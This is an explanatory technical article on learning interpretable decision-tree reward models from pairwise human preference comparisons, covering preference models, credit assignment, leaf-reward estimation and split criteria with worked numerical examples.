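# Tree-structured reward models learned from human preference comparisons

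## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what a tree changes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (such as the software that steers a simulated car) learns by trial and error. A reward tree is a decision tree that assigns a number, the reward, to each moment of the agent's behaviour. An algorithm fits the tree to judgements, made by people or by a program that stands in for them, about which of two stretches of behaviour is better. Reward trees are attractive because a person can read a small one and check what it will reward before any agent trains on it.

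Four terms recur throughout. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that the agent produces in one episode or part of one. A *reward* scores a single step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected return as large as possible. (Many algorithms also discount later rewards. The formulas below leave that out, as the reward-tree papers do when they model people's judgements.)

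For most real tasks somebody has to write the reward, though textbooks usually treat it as part of the environment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. So they had people watch pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. A neural network learned a reward from these choices while the agent trained on that reward. The contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair, and between half an hour and five hours over a whole task.

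### Why people compare instead of scoring

Most people would struggle to say why a slice of cake deserves a 7 and not an 8, but could easily say that they prefer chocolate cake to carrot cake. This example comes from *DT-PBO* (2025), a method for finding a person's favourite option from comparisons. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) cite experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and gave less variable answers. This is partly because a person who gives scores has to keep a scale fixed in memory, and it drifts during the session. Christiano and colleagues, however, found that comparisons were easier for people in some domains, and about as useful as scores for learning.

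The drawback of comparisons is that each answer carries very little information. A choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit, and it applies to the whole trajectory without showing which steps led to the choice. Working out which steps did is the problem of credit assignment, and it comes up at every stage of fitting a reward tree.

### From returns to probabilities

To learn from such answers, an algorithm needs a preference model, a formula that turns two trajectories' returns into the probability that a person prefers one of them. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Writing $G(A)$ for the return of trajectory A,

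$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}.$$

When the two returns are equal, the probability that a person prefers A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two ratings predicting who will win. Fitting the model means searching for the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. Some versions divide the gap by a constant, called the temperature, which sets how sharply people respond to the gap. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

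Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, introduced reward trees with an older model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Thurstone treated the quality of each option as a normally distributed quantity. If $\mu_A$ is the mean for trajectory A, and $C$ holds the variances and covariances, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{C_{AA} + C_{BB} - 2C_{AB}}}\right),$$

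where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is again a difference in returns. The denominator is the standard deviation of that difference, so the same lead counts for less when the estimates are shaky. Bewley and Lecue wanted that extra term because it helps an algorithm choose which pair to show next. A simplified version, Thurstone's Case V, sets the denominator to 1. The choice between the two models seems to matter little: Bewley and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry in the follow-up and reported hardly any change in the result.

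### The assumption that people add up rewards

Both formulas start from a return for each trajectory. This makes the strong assumption that a person values every step separately, adds the values without favouring any part of the trajectory, and judges by the totals. Bewley and Lecue concede in an appendix that the main advantage of this assumption "lies in its simplicity and mathematical convenience". People remember the most intense moments and the last ones better than the rest. They also judge by what nearly happened, or by what they expect to happen next. In their human experiments, Bewley and Lecue played the two videos side by side, in a loop and without a time limit. This should weaken the effects of memory, but it does not address people's guesses about the future.

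Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, rejected the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. In one of their examples, a speeding car heads for a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash, while in a second clip the car escapes the wall with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward and the crash has not happened yet, so the first clip has the higher sum. They proposed using regret instead, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. On preferences collected from people in a grid-world driving task, regret predicted the answers better than the sum did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that suited people better.

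How much this hurts reward trees is unclear. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models coincide when the environment has no randomness and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Bewley and Lecue compare whole episodes of fixed length, so nobody has to guess what happens after the video stops, although their episodes can start in different states. The objection is therefore weaker for their method than for methods that use two-second clips.

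Another response is to change how people judge instead of changing the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed subjects the computed returns, trained them to judge by a given model, or only reworded the question. Showing the returns worked well, but it requires knowing the reward in advance. Training also worked, though in a follow-up, subjects trained on one of the models did not apply it to a new task, possibly because they were tired. Rewording helped only in some settings. The sum remains the default. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), for example, applies Bradley-Terry to the discounted sum of rewards in each trajectory. The reward-tree papers of both research groups discussed below also use the sum.

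### Decision trees and their splits

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then tests. An input starts at the top, and each internal node applies a test, called a split, that sends it down one of two branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. In a reward tree, the input describes a state, a state-action pair, or a transition from one state to the next, and the output is a reward.

In an axis-aligned tree, every split compares one feature with a threshold, such as "distance to goal below 1". Each leaf then covers a box in feature space, which a person can describe by listing its sides. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of several features, and *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* (1994) describes the resulting regions as polygons. This can save many splits. If a vehicle may go faster the further it is from an obstacle, a single slanted line through speed and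 distance captures the rule, while an axis-aligned tree has to approximate the line with a staircase. But "0.7 times distance minus 0.4 times speed" is harder to understand than a threshold on distance, and the difficulty grows with the number of features in the sum.

Each node of a soft tree sends an input down both branches with learned probabilities, so a small change in the weights causes a small change in the output, and gradient descent can train the whole tree at once. Later reward trees borrowed the version in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017), whose splits are oblique as well as soft. The tree's soft output averages all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one, while its maximum-path output uses only the most probable leaf. Frosst and Hinton, who were classifying images and other data, got slightly better accuracy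 from the average, but they used the most probable leaf because explaining the average involves every node in the tree.

### A return as a count of steps

With a hard tree (one that sends each input to exactly one leaf), the sum-of-rewards assumption takes a very simple form. Every step falls in some leaf, and all the steps in a leaf earn the same reward. Grouping the steps by leaf gives

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{l} n_l(\tau)\, r_l,$$

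where $n_l(\tau)$ is the number of steps that trajectory $\tau$ spends in leaf $l$ and $r_l$ is that leaf's reward. Bewley and Lecue build their whole method on this expression. A trajectory of several hundred steps shrinks to a short list of counts, one per leaf, and the predicted preference between two trajectories depends only on how their counts differ.

A small example will serve for the sections that follow. There is one feature, distance to the goal, and one split at 1, which gives a near leaf and a far leaf. Three trajectories last 10 steps each. Somebody has compared all three pairs and prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. Give the near leaf a reward of 1 and the far leaf 0:

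| Trajectory | Steps in near leaf | Steps in far leaf | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 1 |

A leads B by 3, so Bradley-Terry gives A over B a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 0.95. It gives B over C 0.98 and A over C 0.999. (Thurstone's Case V gives 0.999 for the same lead of 3, but only because it uses a narrower spread. With a standard deviation of 1.8, it also gives about 0.95.) Swapping the two leaf rewards lowers the probability of the first label to 0.05, so the labels favour a high reward for the near leaf.

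The labels don't determine the rewards uniquely. Rewards of 0 and −1 produce returns of −2, −5 and −9, with the same gaps and therefore the same probabilities. This shift is harmless when episodes have a fixed length, but it would matter a good deal if the agent could end an episode early, since an agent that loses a point per step has a reason to stop.

The counts also leave out the order of the steps and their exact distances. A's return would still be 8 if it had spent its eight near steps at the start and then moved away. A step at distance 0.9 earns as much as a step at 0.1, so an agent trained on this tree has no incentive to come closer once it is inside the boundary. The person who preferred A also never said that distance was the reason.

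### Tree policies and trees fitted afterwards

Decision trees are also used elsewhere in reinforcement learning, mostly for purposes other than modeling reward. In a tree policy, the leaves hold actions, as in "if the pole leans left, push left". Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained soft tree policies and then converted them to ordinary trees. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, avoided the conversion by training axis-aligned tree policies directly. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* describes PASTEL, a method that uses comparisons to guide a search among tree policies. It was tested with synthetic preferences, and the tree it gives the user to read is still a policy rather than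 a reward model.

A tree can also imitate a neural network that somebody has already trained. VIPER, a well-known algorithm for this, learns a neural-network policy first and then fits a tree to its decisions. Such a tree is only an approximation, and the agent may do something that the tree does not predict. Marton and colleagues add that the trees VIPER learns, at around 1,000 nodes, suit automatic verification better than human reading. A reward tree avoids the mismatch because the agent trains on the tree's own output. (That holds only if the agent trains on the same version of the tree that people read, which becomes a real question with soft trees.)

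Most work on explaining reinforcement learning agents concerns what they do. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action. The survey lists 10 works with inherently readable tree policies and 17 with trees that imitate another policy, but learned rewards are not among its three main targets of explanation. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, argue that the reward is more useful to explain. Explaining a policy shows what triggers an action but not why the agent learned to respond that way. A policy also depends on a particular body and environment, whereas a reward can indicate how an agent would act with different ones. However, a readable reward does not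 make the policy trained on it readable, and the agent in the reward-tree experiments is usually a neural network.

### Two lines of work

Before reward trees, researchers mostly used linear models or neural networks to learn rewards from comparisons. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, which is easy to read but can express very little. For example, no linear function of distance can be high within a distance of 1 and equally low everywhere beyond it. Neural networks can express that and far more, but nobody can tell what reward a network has learned by reading its weights.

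Bewley and Lecue posted the first reward-tree paper in December 2021 and presented it in May 2022. Their axis-aligned trees have no useful gradient, so the algorithm first estimates a return for every trajectory, then spreads the returns over the leaves, and finally grows and prunes the tree. They tested it on four simulated control tasks, with labels from an oracle (a program that compares trajectories using the task's known reward) and from people, including a survey of 62 participants. Bewley and colleagues revised the method in October 2022 and moved to harder tasks, in which one aircraft has to manoeuvre relative to another.

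The other line began with a 2022 workshop abstract by Kalra and Brown, *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*, and the full paper reached its current form in October 2024. They used Frosst and Hinton's soft tree and trained the whole tree at once on the Bradley-Terry formula. They object that the earlier method's staged procedure is complicated and that its boxes do not scale to images, where a threshold on one pixel means almost nothing. They tested their method on tasks ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to Atari games with pixel inputs.

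The two groups disagree about how to build the tree, but both want one because a neural-network reward is opaque. Nobody can judge from the network itself whether it matches what people meant. Kalra and Brown stress that a developer often has to complete a full training run before finding out that the reward was wrong. Tools that highlight influential inputs can be used to probe the finished network, but *DT-PBO* makes the general objection that explanations produced afterwards only approximate a model and can mislead. The case for trees depends on the tree staying small enough to read and on its splits using features that mean something to the reader. Bewley and Lecue start from meaningful features such as position and speed, while Kalra and Brown start from pixels and have to work out after training what each split responds to.

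## From comparisons of whole trajectories to a reward for each leaf

Gradient descent, the usual way to fit a neural-network reward, computes how the loss (the mismatch between predictions and labels) changes when each weight moves slightly. This computation doesn't help choose a hard split. Suppose the threshold in the example moves from 1 to 0.99. Unless a recorded step lies between those two distances, every step stays in the same leaf, so the counts and the loss don't change. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the loss jumps wherever a step changes leaf. A split also can't change gradually from testing distance to testing speed. Only the leaf rewards can be adjusted smoothly, and they are meaningful only once the splits are in place.

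Bewley and Lecue would ideally find the splits, the leaf rewards and the variances of those rewards all at once, by minimising the error of Thurstone's formula on the labels. That search is intractable, so they replace it with a series of smaller problems. The first stage gives every trajectory a score. The second turns those scores into leaf rewards for whatever tree is currently in place, and the algorithm repeats it for each split that it considers. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that gradient methods for trees exist. But the ones they cite produce oblique splits, and their aircraft tasks have 30 features, which would make each split very hard to read. (The axis-aligned tree policies that Marton and colleagues trained directly came a year later.)

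### A score for each trajectory

The first stage gives each trajectory a single score, without using what happens inside it. A label $y$ is the labeller's probability that the first trajectory of a pair is better. Under Thurstone's Case V, this probability equals $\Phi(\mu_i - \mu_j)$, where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the two trajectories' scores, so applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the label gives the gap between them. A label of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 1.28. A label of exactly 1 would require an infinite gap, so Bewley and Lecue keep all labels slightly away from 0 and 1.

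Every comparison thus yields one equation, and the equations usually contradict each other. Least squares finds the scores with the smallest total squared error:

$$\tilde{\mu} = (A^\top A)^{-1} A^\top \Phi^{-1}(y).$$

The matrix $A$ has one row per comparison, with a 1 in the first trajectory's column, a −1 in the second trajectory's column, and zeros elsewhere.

In the example, suppose all three labels (A over B, B over C, A over C) have a probability of 0.9. Each label then implies a gap of 1.28, but these gaps are inconsistent, because the first two add up to 2.56 between A and C. When a labeller has compared every pair once, the least-squares value for a trajectory is the sum of its gaps divided by the number of trajectories. A gets $(1.28 + 1.28)/3$, or about 0.85. B's win and loss cancel, so it gets 0, and C gets −0.85. The gap between A and C is then 1.71, wider than its label implies,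 and the other two gaps are narrower.

When not every pair has been compared, the method also accounts for the strength of each object's opponents. *A graph interpretation of the least squares ranking method* (Csató, 2015) gives an example with seven objects, two of which each won one more comparison than they lost. One scores 1.81 and the other −0.19, because the first beat an object that beat the second.

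The inverse in the formula does not exist because, as Csató shows, each row of $A^\top A$ sums to zero. This is because adding the same number to every score leaves all the gaps unchanged. Fixing the sum of the scores at zero, as in the example above, makes the solution unique, but only if a chain of comparisons links every trajectory to every other. Bewley and Lecue guarantee such a chain by including in each new pair at least one trajectory that already has a label.

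### From scores to leaf rewards

A trajectory's score doesn't reveal which of its steps earned it. Bewley and Lecue therefore make what they regard as the weakest assumption available and divide the score equally among the steps. In an episode of $T$ steps, each step of trajectory $\tau_i$ receives $\tilde{\mu}_i/T$. The reward of a leaf is the average of these amounts over all the labelled steps that fall in it:

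$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_l(\tau_i)\,\tilde{\mu}_i/T}{\sum_i n_l(\tau_i)}.$$

*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020) uses the same idea outside preference learning. It spreads a delayed return evenly over the steps that led to it, and calls this non-committal, or maximum-entropy, credit assignment.

In the example, each step of A is worth 0.085, each step of B nothing, and each step of C −0.085. The near leaf contains eight steps from A, five from B and one from C, so its reward is $(8 - 1) \times 0.085 / 14$, or about 0.043. The far leaf contains two, five and nine, which gives $(2 - 9) \times 0.085 / 16$, or about −0.037. Adding up the leaf rewards along each trajectory gives the returns that the tree predicts:

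| Trajectory | Score from the comparisons | Score per step | Return predicted by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.085 | 0.27 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| C | −0.85 | −0.085 | −0.29 |

The ranking is unchanged, but the gap between A and C has shrunk from 1.71 to about 0.56. Each of A's two far steps gets as much credit as each of its eight near steps, which raises the far leaf's reward. C's single near step lowers the near leaf's reward, and B's zeros move both rewards towards zero. Each predicted return is a weighted average of all the trajectories' scores. For A, the weights are 48% on its own score, 35% on B's and 17% on C's. To preserve the full gap, the two leaf rewards would have to differ by 0.24, but both are averages of numbers between −0.085 and 0.085, so they can differ by at most 0.17. The shrinkage would disappear only if no leaf contained steps from trajectories with different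 scores.

With two leaves and fixed-length episodes, the shrinkage doesn't change which policy is best, because it only multiplies every reward by the same positive number and adds a constant. With more leaves, some rewards shrink more than others, so an agent may trade them off differently. Equal division also rewards places that good trajectories only passed through, which caused some of the method's later failures.

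Part of the difficulty comes from comparing whole episodes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also compares whole episodes, accepting that this makes credit assignment harder, because sums of reward are a poor guide to how people judge short clips. Extra information can help with credit assignment. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the steps of labelled trajectories with expert demonstrations to decide how much each step should count, and performance got worse as the weights became more even. This is only indirect evidence about reward trees. With perfectly even weights, that method uses the ordinary sum of rewards, in which the fitted rewards can still differ from step to step, whereas Bewley and Lecue, whose method needs no demonstrations, divide the score itself evenly.

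### The variance of a leaf

Each leaf also has a variance, the average squared distance between the leaf's reward and the per-step scores that went into it:

$$\Sigma_{ll} = \frac{\sum_i n_l(\tau_i)\left(\tilde{\mu}_i/T - r_l\right)^2}{\sum_i n_l(\tau_i)}.$$

A leaf's variance is small when only similar trajectories visit it and large when good and bad trajectories share it. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.054 for the near leaf and 0.060 for the far leaf, both larger than the rewards. The standard deviation measures disagreement within a leaf and is not a standard error, so it doesn't necessarily fall as labels accumulate. But in one run of FoodLava, a maze task with labels from an oracle, one leaf kept its boundaries from the second batch of labels to the tenth, while its mean rose slightly and its variance gradually fell.

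Case V, which sets the denominator to 1, turns the shrunken predicted gap of 0.56 into a probability of 0.71 that A beats C. When Bewley and Lecue check a finished tree against the labels, they instead use Thurstone's full formula, which divides the gap by its standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is also about 0.56, so the probability rises to 0.84, much closer to the label of 0.9.

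### The estimators that Bewley and Lecue dropped

Bewley and Lecue chose this procedure after trying several others, which they describe in an appendix. They explain their choice without giving figures, so it is hard to judge how large the differences were.

Bewley and Lecue first computed the trajectory scores with the Bradley-Terry model, using two standard fitting algorithms. Both tended to score most trajectories very close to zero and a few outliers several orders of magnitude higher, so the outliers dominated the leaf averages. A single wrong label often reshuffled the whole ranking. The least-squares scores were far more evenly spread and roughly normally distributed. Some of the skew may have arisen because algorithms of this kind usually output a positive strength for each item, while the score in the Bradley-Terry formula is the logarithm of that strength. Bewley and Lecue do not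 mention taking logarithms.

An alternative to averaging is a second least-squares fit, which chooses the leaf rewards whose sums come closest to the trajectory scores. In the worked example, this gives the leaves about 0.129 and −0.113, and the gap between A and C comes to 1.70, almost the full amount. But least squares can give extreme rewards to leaves that few trajectories visit. Suppose a further split moves one of A's eight near steps into a leaf of its own. Least squares can now match all three scores exactly, but only by giving that leaf 0.32, three times the reward of the near leaf, based on a single step. Averaging would give it 0.085. Bewley and Lecue repeatedly saw extreme rewards in leaves that only very good or very bad trajectories had visited, and rewards near zero in many others. Least squares also fits all the leaves jointly, so splitting one changes the rewards of the rest.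 With averaging, a split affects only the leaf it divides, and the tree can be built with fast off-the-shelf code for regression trees.

TrueSkill, a Microsoft system that rates video-game players from the results of team matches, worked better. The leaves became the players, the trajectories the teams, and the labels the match results. TrueSkill allows for players who take part in only some of a match, and this partial play corresponds to the share of time that a trajectory spends in a leaf. For a fixed tree, the rewards were robust and very plausible, and the method didn't need trajectory scores. But each new split changes the number of players, so the whole calculation has to be rerun. That took seconds for every candidate threshold, and the algorithm tries every value in the labelled trajectories as a threshold.

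### The return to Bradley-Terry

In the 2022 revision, Bewley and colleagues went back to Bradley-Terry for the trajectory scores, mainly for consistency with other work. In the 2023 aircraft paper, they add that they also wanted to stop clipping the labels, which they found awkward and which biases the probabilities. Clipping also sets the scale of the scores. If the labels in the example were 0.99 instead of 0.9, A's score would be 1.55.

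The new first stage searches by gradient descent for the scores $g$ that make the labels most probable,

$$\min_{g} \sum_{i \succ j} \log\left(1 + e^{-(g_i - g_j)}\right),$$

where the sum runs over all labels in which somebody preferred trajectory $i$ to trajectory $j$. (Gradients work here because no tree is involved yet.) Taken alone, this problem need not have a finite answer. A has won all its comparisons, so raising its score always makes the labels a little more probable. In practice the search stops when the loss barely changes, and the program then rescales the scores so that their standard deviation equals the average length of a trajectory. In the 2022 version it also shifts them so that either the lowest or the highest score is zero.

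If the lowest score is set to zero, A, B and C score about 24.5, 12.2 and 0, and the near and far leaves get rewards of 1.84 and 0.69, which are easier to read than 0.043 and −0.037. The predicted gap between A and C is 8.0, still about a third of the original 24.5, because the second stage is the same average. Bewley and colleagues admit that this averaging looks naive. They defend it as more robust than the alternatives, quick to compute, and traceable, since anyone can list which trajectories contributed to a leaf's reward and how many steps each contributed.

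### The constant that comparisons leave open

Shifting every leaf reward by the same amount, as in the earlier switch from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1, does not change any comparison in the example. The labels constrain the leaf rewards only through differences in how many steps two trajectories spend in each leaf. If the trajectories are equally long, these differences sum to zero, so no number of labels can determine the overall level of the rewards.

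The level of the rewards matters when an agent can end an episode early. Adding 0.05 to the leaf rewards of 0.043 and −0.037 makes both positive, which gives such an agent a reason to prolong the episode. Knox and colleagues describe a maze with a reward of −1 per step, where the best policy is to reach the goal quickly. If the reward is changed to +1, the best policy is never to reach the goal, yet all preferences between segments of equal length stay the same. In their episodic grid worlds, the sum-of-rewards model performed very badly without a correction for this, with both human and synthetic labels.

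A wrong constant can also go unnoticed. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two versions of a task in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. The reward is +1 everywhere in one version and −1 everywhere in the other. An algorithm that gives every state a negative reward does well on the second version even if it has learned nothing about the task.

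The simplest remedy is to make all episodes equally long. Christiano and colleagues did this to avoid a related problem, since ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals information about the task. They replaced such endings with a penalty. Bewley and Lecue also used fixed lengths. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests instead treating each episode as continuing forever after its end in a state with zero reward. This fixes the zero point of the reward scale, because no constant can be added to the reward in that state.

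Bewley and colleagues choose the sign by hand. For their landing task, whose episodes can end early, they make all rewards negative, since ending usually means success. For the two fixed-length tasks they use positive rewards, which they find slightly easier to interpret. The choice for the landing task is sensible, but it uses knowledge about the task that did not come from the comparisons.

They add that the sign constraint has "no effect on any measure of preference reconstruction". This is true of the trajectory scores, but may not be true of the tree when trajectories differ in length. Suppose X spends four steps near and one far, Y spends four near and six far, and the labeller prefers X. With scores of 1 for X and 0 for Y, the leaf averages give X a return of 0.43 and Y 0.57, which reverses the labeller's preference. With scores of 0 and −1, they give −0.29 and −0.71, which matches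 it. The gap between the scores is 1 in both cases, but because each score is divided by the trajectory's length, shifting both scores equally changes the reward per step more for a short trajectory than for a long one, so the leaves shift by different amounts.

### How much comparisons can recover

The constant is one example of a wider problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, even if the data were unlimited. The ambiguity is harmless if every function in the group leads to the same result in the intended use, such as the same best policy. The constant can therefore be harmless when episodes have a fixed length but cause serious failures when their length varies.

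Error-free preference labels can reveal less about rewards than labels with some errors. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. A loss is worth −10. The gamble is the better action if a win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. An error-free labeller who compares single outcomes gives identical labels in both cases, preferring a win to safety and safety to a loss. A labeller who sometimes errs would reveal more, because errors are rarer when the difference in reward is large. Longer trajectories can also help. Here, comparing a win plus a loss with two safe choices would show which action is better, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a counterexample for any fixed length.

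The main oracle in the aircraft experiments never made a mistake. Bewley and colleagues also tested oracles that made random errors, and found no large drop in performance until about 20% of the labels were wrong.

All of these results assume that the labeller judges by the sum of rewards, which Bewley and Lecue doubt. Labellers may also be influenced by their guesses about the future, and Bewley and Lecue's only reassurance is that methods which ignore such guesses have worked anyway. Equal division worsens the problem of the peak-end rule, the bias towards intense and final moments, because even if the last few steps decided the label, most of the credit goes to the other steps. Bewley and colleagues tested an oracle that gave less weight to earlier steps, and the trees still performed well, though such an oracle is a crude stand-in for a person. On Knox and colleagues' human data, which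 contains 1,812 preferences from 50 people, predicting preferences from the sum of rewards gave a loss of 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing and 0.57 for predicting from regret.

Some newer work builds the psychology into the model. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) deals with people who step in to correct a robot. One of its two hypotheses, taken from the peak-end rule, is that the behaviour's value rises to a peak and then falls until the person intervenes. The algorithm alternates between estimating where the peak was and refitting the values. No reward tree does anything comparable so far.

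Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the preference model is wrong, fitting Bradley-Terry finds the version of the model closest to people's actual choice probabilities, with more weight on the pairs that occur more often in the data. No Bradley-Terry scores fit the worked example exactly. If A beats B with odds of 9 to 1 and B beats C with the same odds, the model implies odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, but the label gives 9 to 1. The scores can therefore change depending on which trajectories the labellers compared, even if nobody changes an opinion. The paper also shows that learning takes fewer labels when preferences are far from even and when the comparisons link the items well.

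*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a more pessimistic result. It assumes that a choice depends on the difference in reward, how much attention the person pays, and a default leaning towards one of the options. With suitable defaults, any set of rewards then fits the observed choice probabilities, so neither more labels nor a larger model can determine which set is right. In the example, one could give the far leaf the higher reward and attribute all three labels to default leanings. That requires a separate default for every pair, and a model with so much freedom could explain anything. But ruling out this explanation requires either an assumption about how people choose or another kind of evidence, and the staged method relies only on an assumption.

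## How splits are chosen and pruned

Once the splits of a reward tree are in place, its leaf rewards can be calculated by averaging the trajectory scores. Finding the splits is harder because there are too many possible trees to try them all. The usual shortcut is a greedy search, which starts with a single leaf containing every recorded step and repeatedly makes the split that most improves some criterion.

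Choosing a split means choosing a leaf to divide, a feature to test and a threshold. Bewley and Lecue try every value that occurs in the labelled trajectories as a threshold, while Bewley and colleagues try the midpoints between neighbouring values. In the aircraft experiments described below, 200 episodes of 20 steps give 4,000 steps, so each of the 30 features has up to 3,999 midpoints and the first split has up to about 120,000 candidates. A greedy search through these candidates can still miss a good tree because it overlooks pairs of splits that help only in combination. Bewley and colleagues name this as something for future methods to improve.

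### Squared error or wrong comparisons

Bewley and Lecue choose the split that most reduces the squared error within the leaves, as classical regression trees do. The squared error of a leaf is its variance times the number of steps in it. If a split sends $n_L$ steps to one new leaf and $n_R$ to the other, and the new rewards are $r_L$ and $r_R$, the squared error falls by

$$\frac{n_L\, n_R}{n_L + n_R}\,(r_L - r_R)^2.$$

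The criterion therefore favours splits that produce two well-filled leaves with very different rewards.

In the three-trajectory example, all 30 steps start in one leaf with a reward of 0 and a total squared error of 0.146. Splitting them into near and far steps at distance 1 removes 0.048 of this error, or about a third.

The labels affect this criterion only through the trajectory scores, so a tree can fit the scores fairly well and still get comparisons wrong. In their 2022 revision, Bewley and colleagues therefore tried a more direct criterion, which is to choose the split that leaves the fewest wrongly predicted comparisons:

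$$\sum_{i \succ j} \left[\,P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) \le 0.5\,\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The condition includes equality, so a tie counts as wrong. Before the first split, A, B and C all have the same return, so all three comparisons are wrong, and after the split at distance 1, none are.

For an example where the two criteria disagree, suppose the tree can also test speed. A spends nine of its ten steps below a speed of 2, B spends all ten, and C spends one. The table also includes a looser distance threshold, 3 instead of 1.

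| Candidate split | Steps below the threshold (A, B, C) | Squared error removed | Predicted returns (A, B, C) | Wrong comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at 1 | 8, 5, 1 | 33% | 0.27, 0.03, −0.29 | 0 |
| Speed at 2 | 9, 10, 1 | 48% | 0.24, 0.34, −0.58 | 1 |
| Distance at 3 | 9, 8, 7 | 4% | 0.04, 0.00, −0.04 | 0 |

Minimising squared error selects the split on speed, which separates most of C's steps from nearly everything else. But the resulting tree ranks B above A, which contradicts a label. A later split may correct the order, but would add another leaf. Minimising the number of wrong comparisons selects a split on distance from the start.

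In the last row, both distance thresholds get every comparison right, so they tie on the count, even though the looser one barely separates the trajectories. The published pseudocode takes the split with the largest reduction and has no rule for ties. A criterion based on the Bradley-Terry likelihood accounts for the size of the gaps, so it would favour the threshold at 1. Bewley and colleagues tried one, but found that it required far more computation and was more prone to overfitting.

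Choosing splits by the number of wrong comparisons can also end the search early, because the tree stops growing as soon as no single split lowers that number, even if two splits together would.

### Separating winners from losers

A third criterion does without trajectory scores altogether. Leenders, Quadt and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Preference Learning*, use it in DT-PBO, the method for finding a person's favourite option. For each candidate split, the algorithm counts the pairs whose winner falls to the right of the threshold and whose loser falls to the left, and it also counts the reverse cases. The consistency score is the difference between the two counts. In the revised version of the paper, the algorithm also divides by the number of pairs $N$ in the node:

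$$S = \frac{|n_{\text{right}} - n_{\text{left}}|}{N}.$$

Suppose someone chooses between two pieces of sushi ten times, and the candidate split is a threshold on oiliness. In seven pairs the chosen piece is above the threshold and the rejected piece is below it, in one pair the reverse is true, and in two pairs both pieces are on the same side. The split's score is (7 − 1)/10, or 0.6.

When the algorithm splits the two new nodes, it ignores the eight pairs that the first split separated, but it still uses them to estimate the values of the leaves. Leenders and colleagues prove that such pairs carry no information about later splits if the difference in value due to the split is larger than any remaining difference between items on opposite sides. This is a strong condition, and the sushi example violates it if the labels are error-free, because one pair is reversed.

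Ignoring separated pairs keeps the trees small, but it leaves fewer comparisons for deeper splits. For independently drawn comparisons, the probability that a split's measured score is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$. With 200 comparisons and an error of 0.2, this bound is less than 4%. With 20 comparisons it is above 1 and therefore uninformative, so splits deep in the tree can rest on very little evidence. In a survey about breast-cancer screening, trees that ignored separated pairs were much easier to read and predicted 63% of unseen choices correctly, compared with 60% for trees that kept them. The difference in accuracy means little, because only two choices per person were left for testing.

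This method doesn't transfer directly to reward trees, because a piece of sushi falls on one side of a threshold, while trajectory A has eight steps on the near side and two on the far side. One could instead score a split by how much more time winners spend on one side than losers do. The distance split at 1 would then score 0.47 and the speed split 0.53, so this adaptation would wrongly rank the speed split higher, as the squared error does. Later splits would also be a problem, because after the distance split the near leaf contains pieces of A, B and C, and nobody has compared those pieces with each other.

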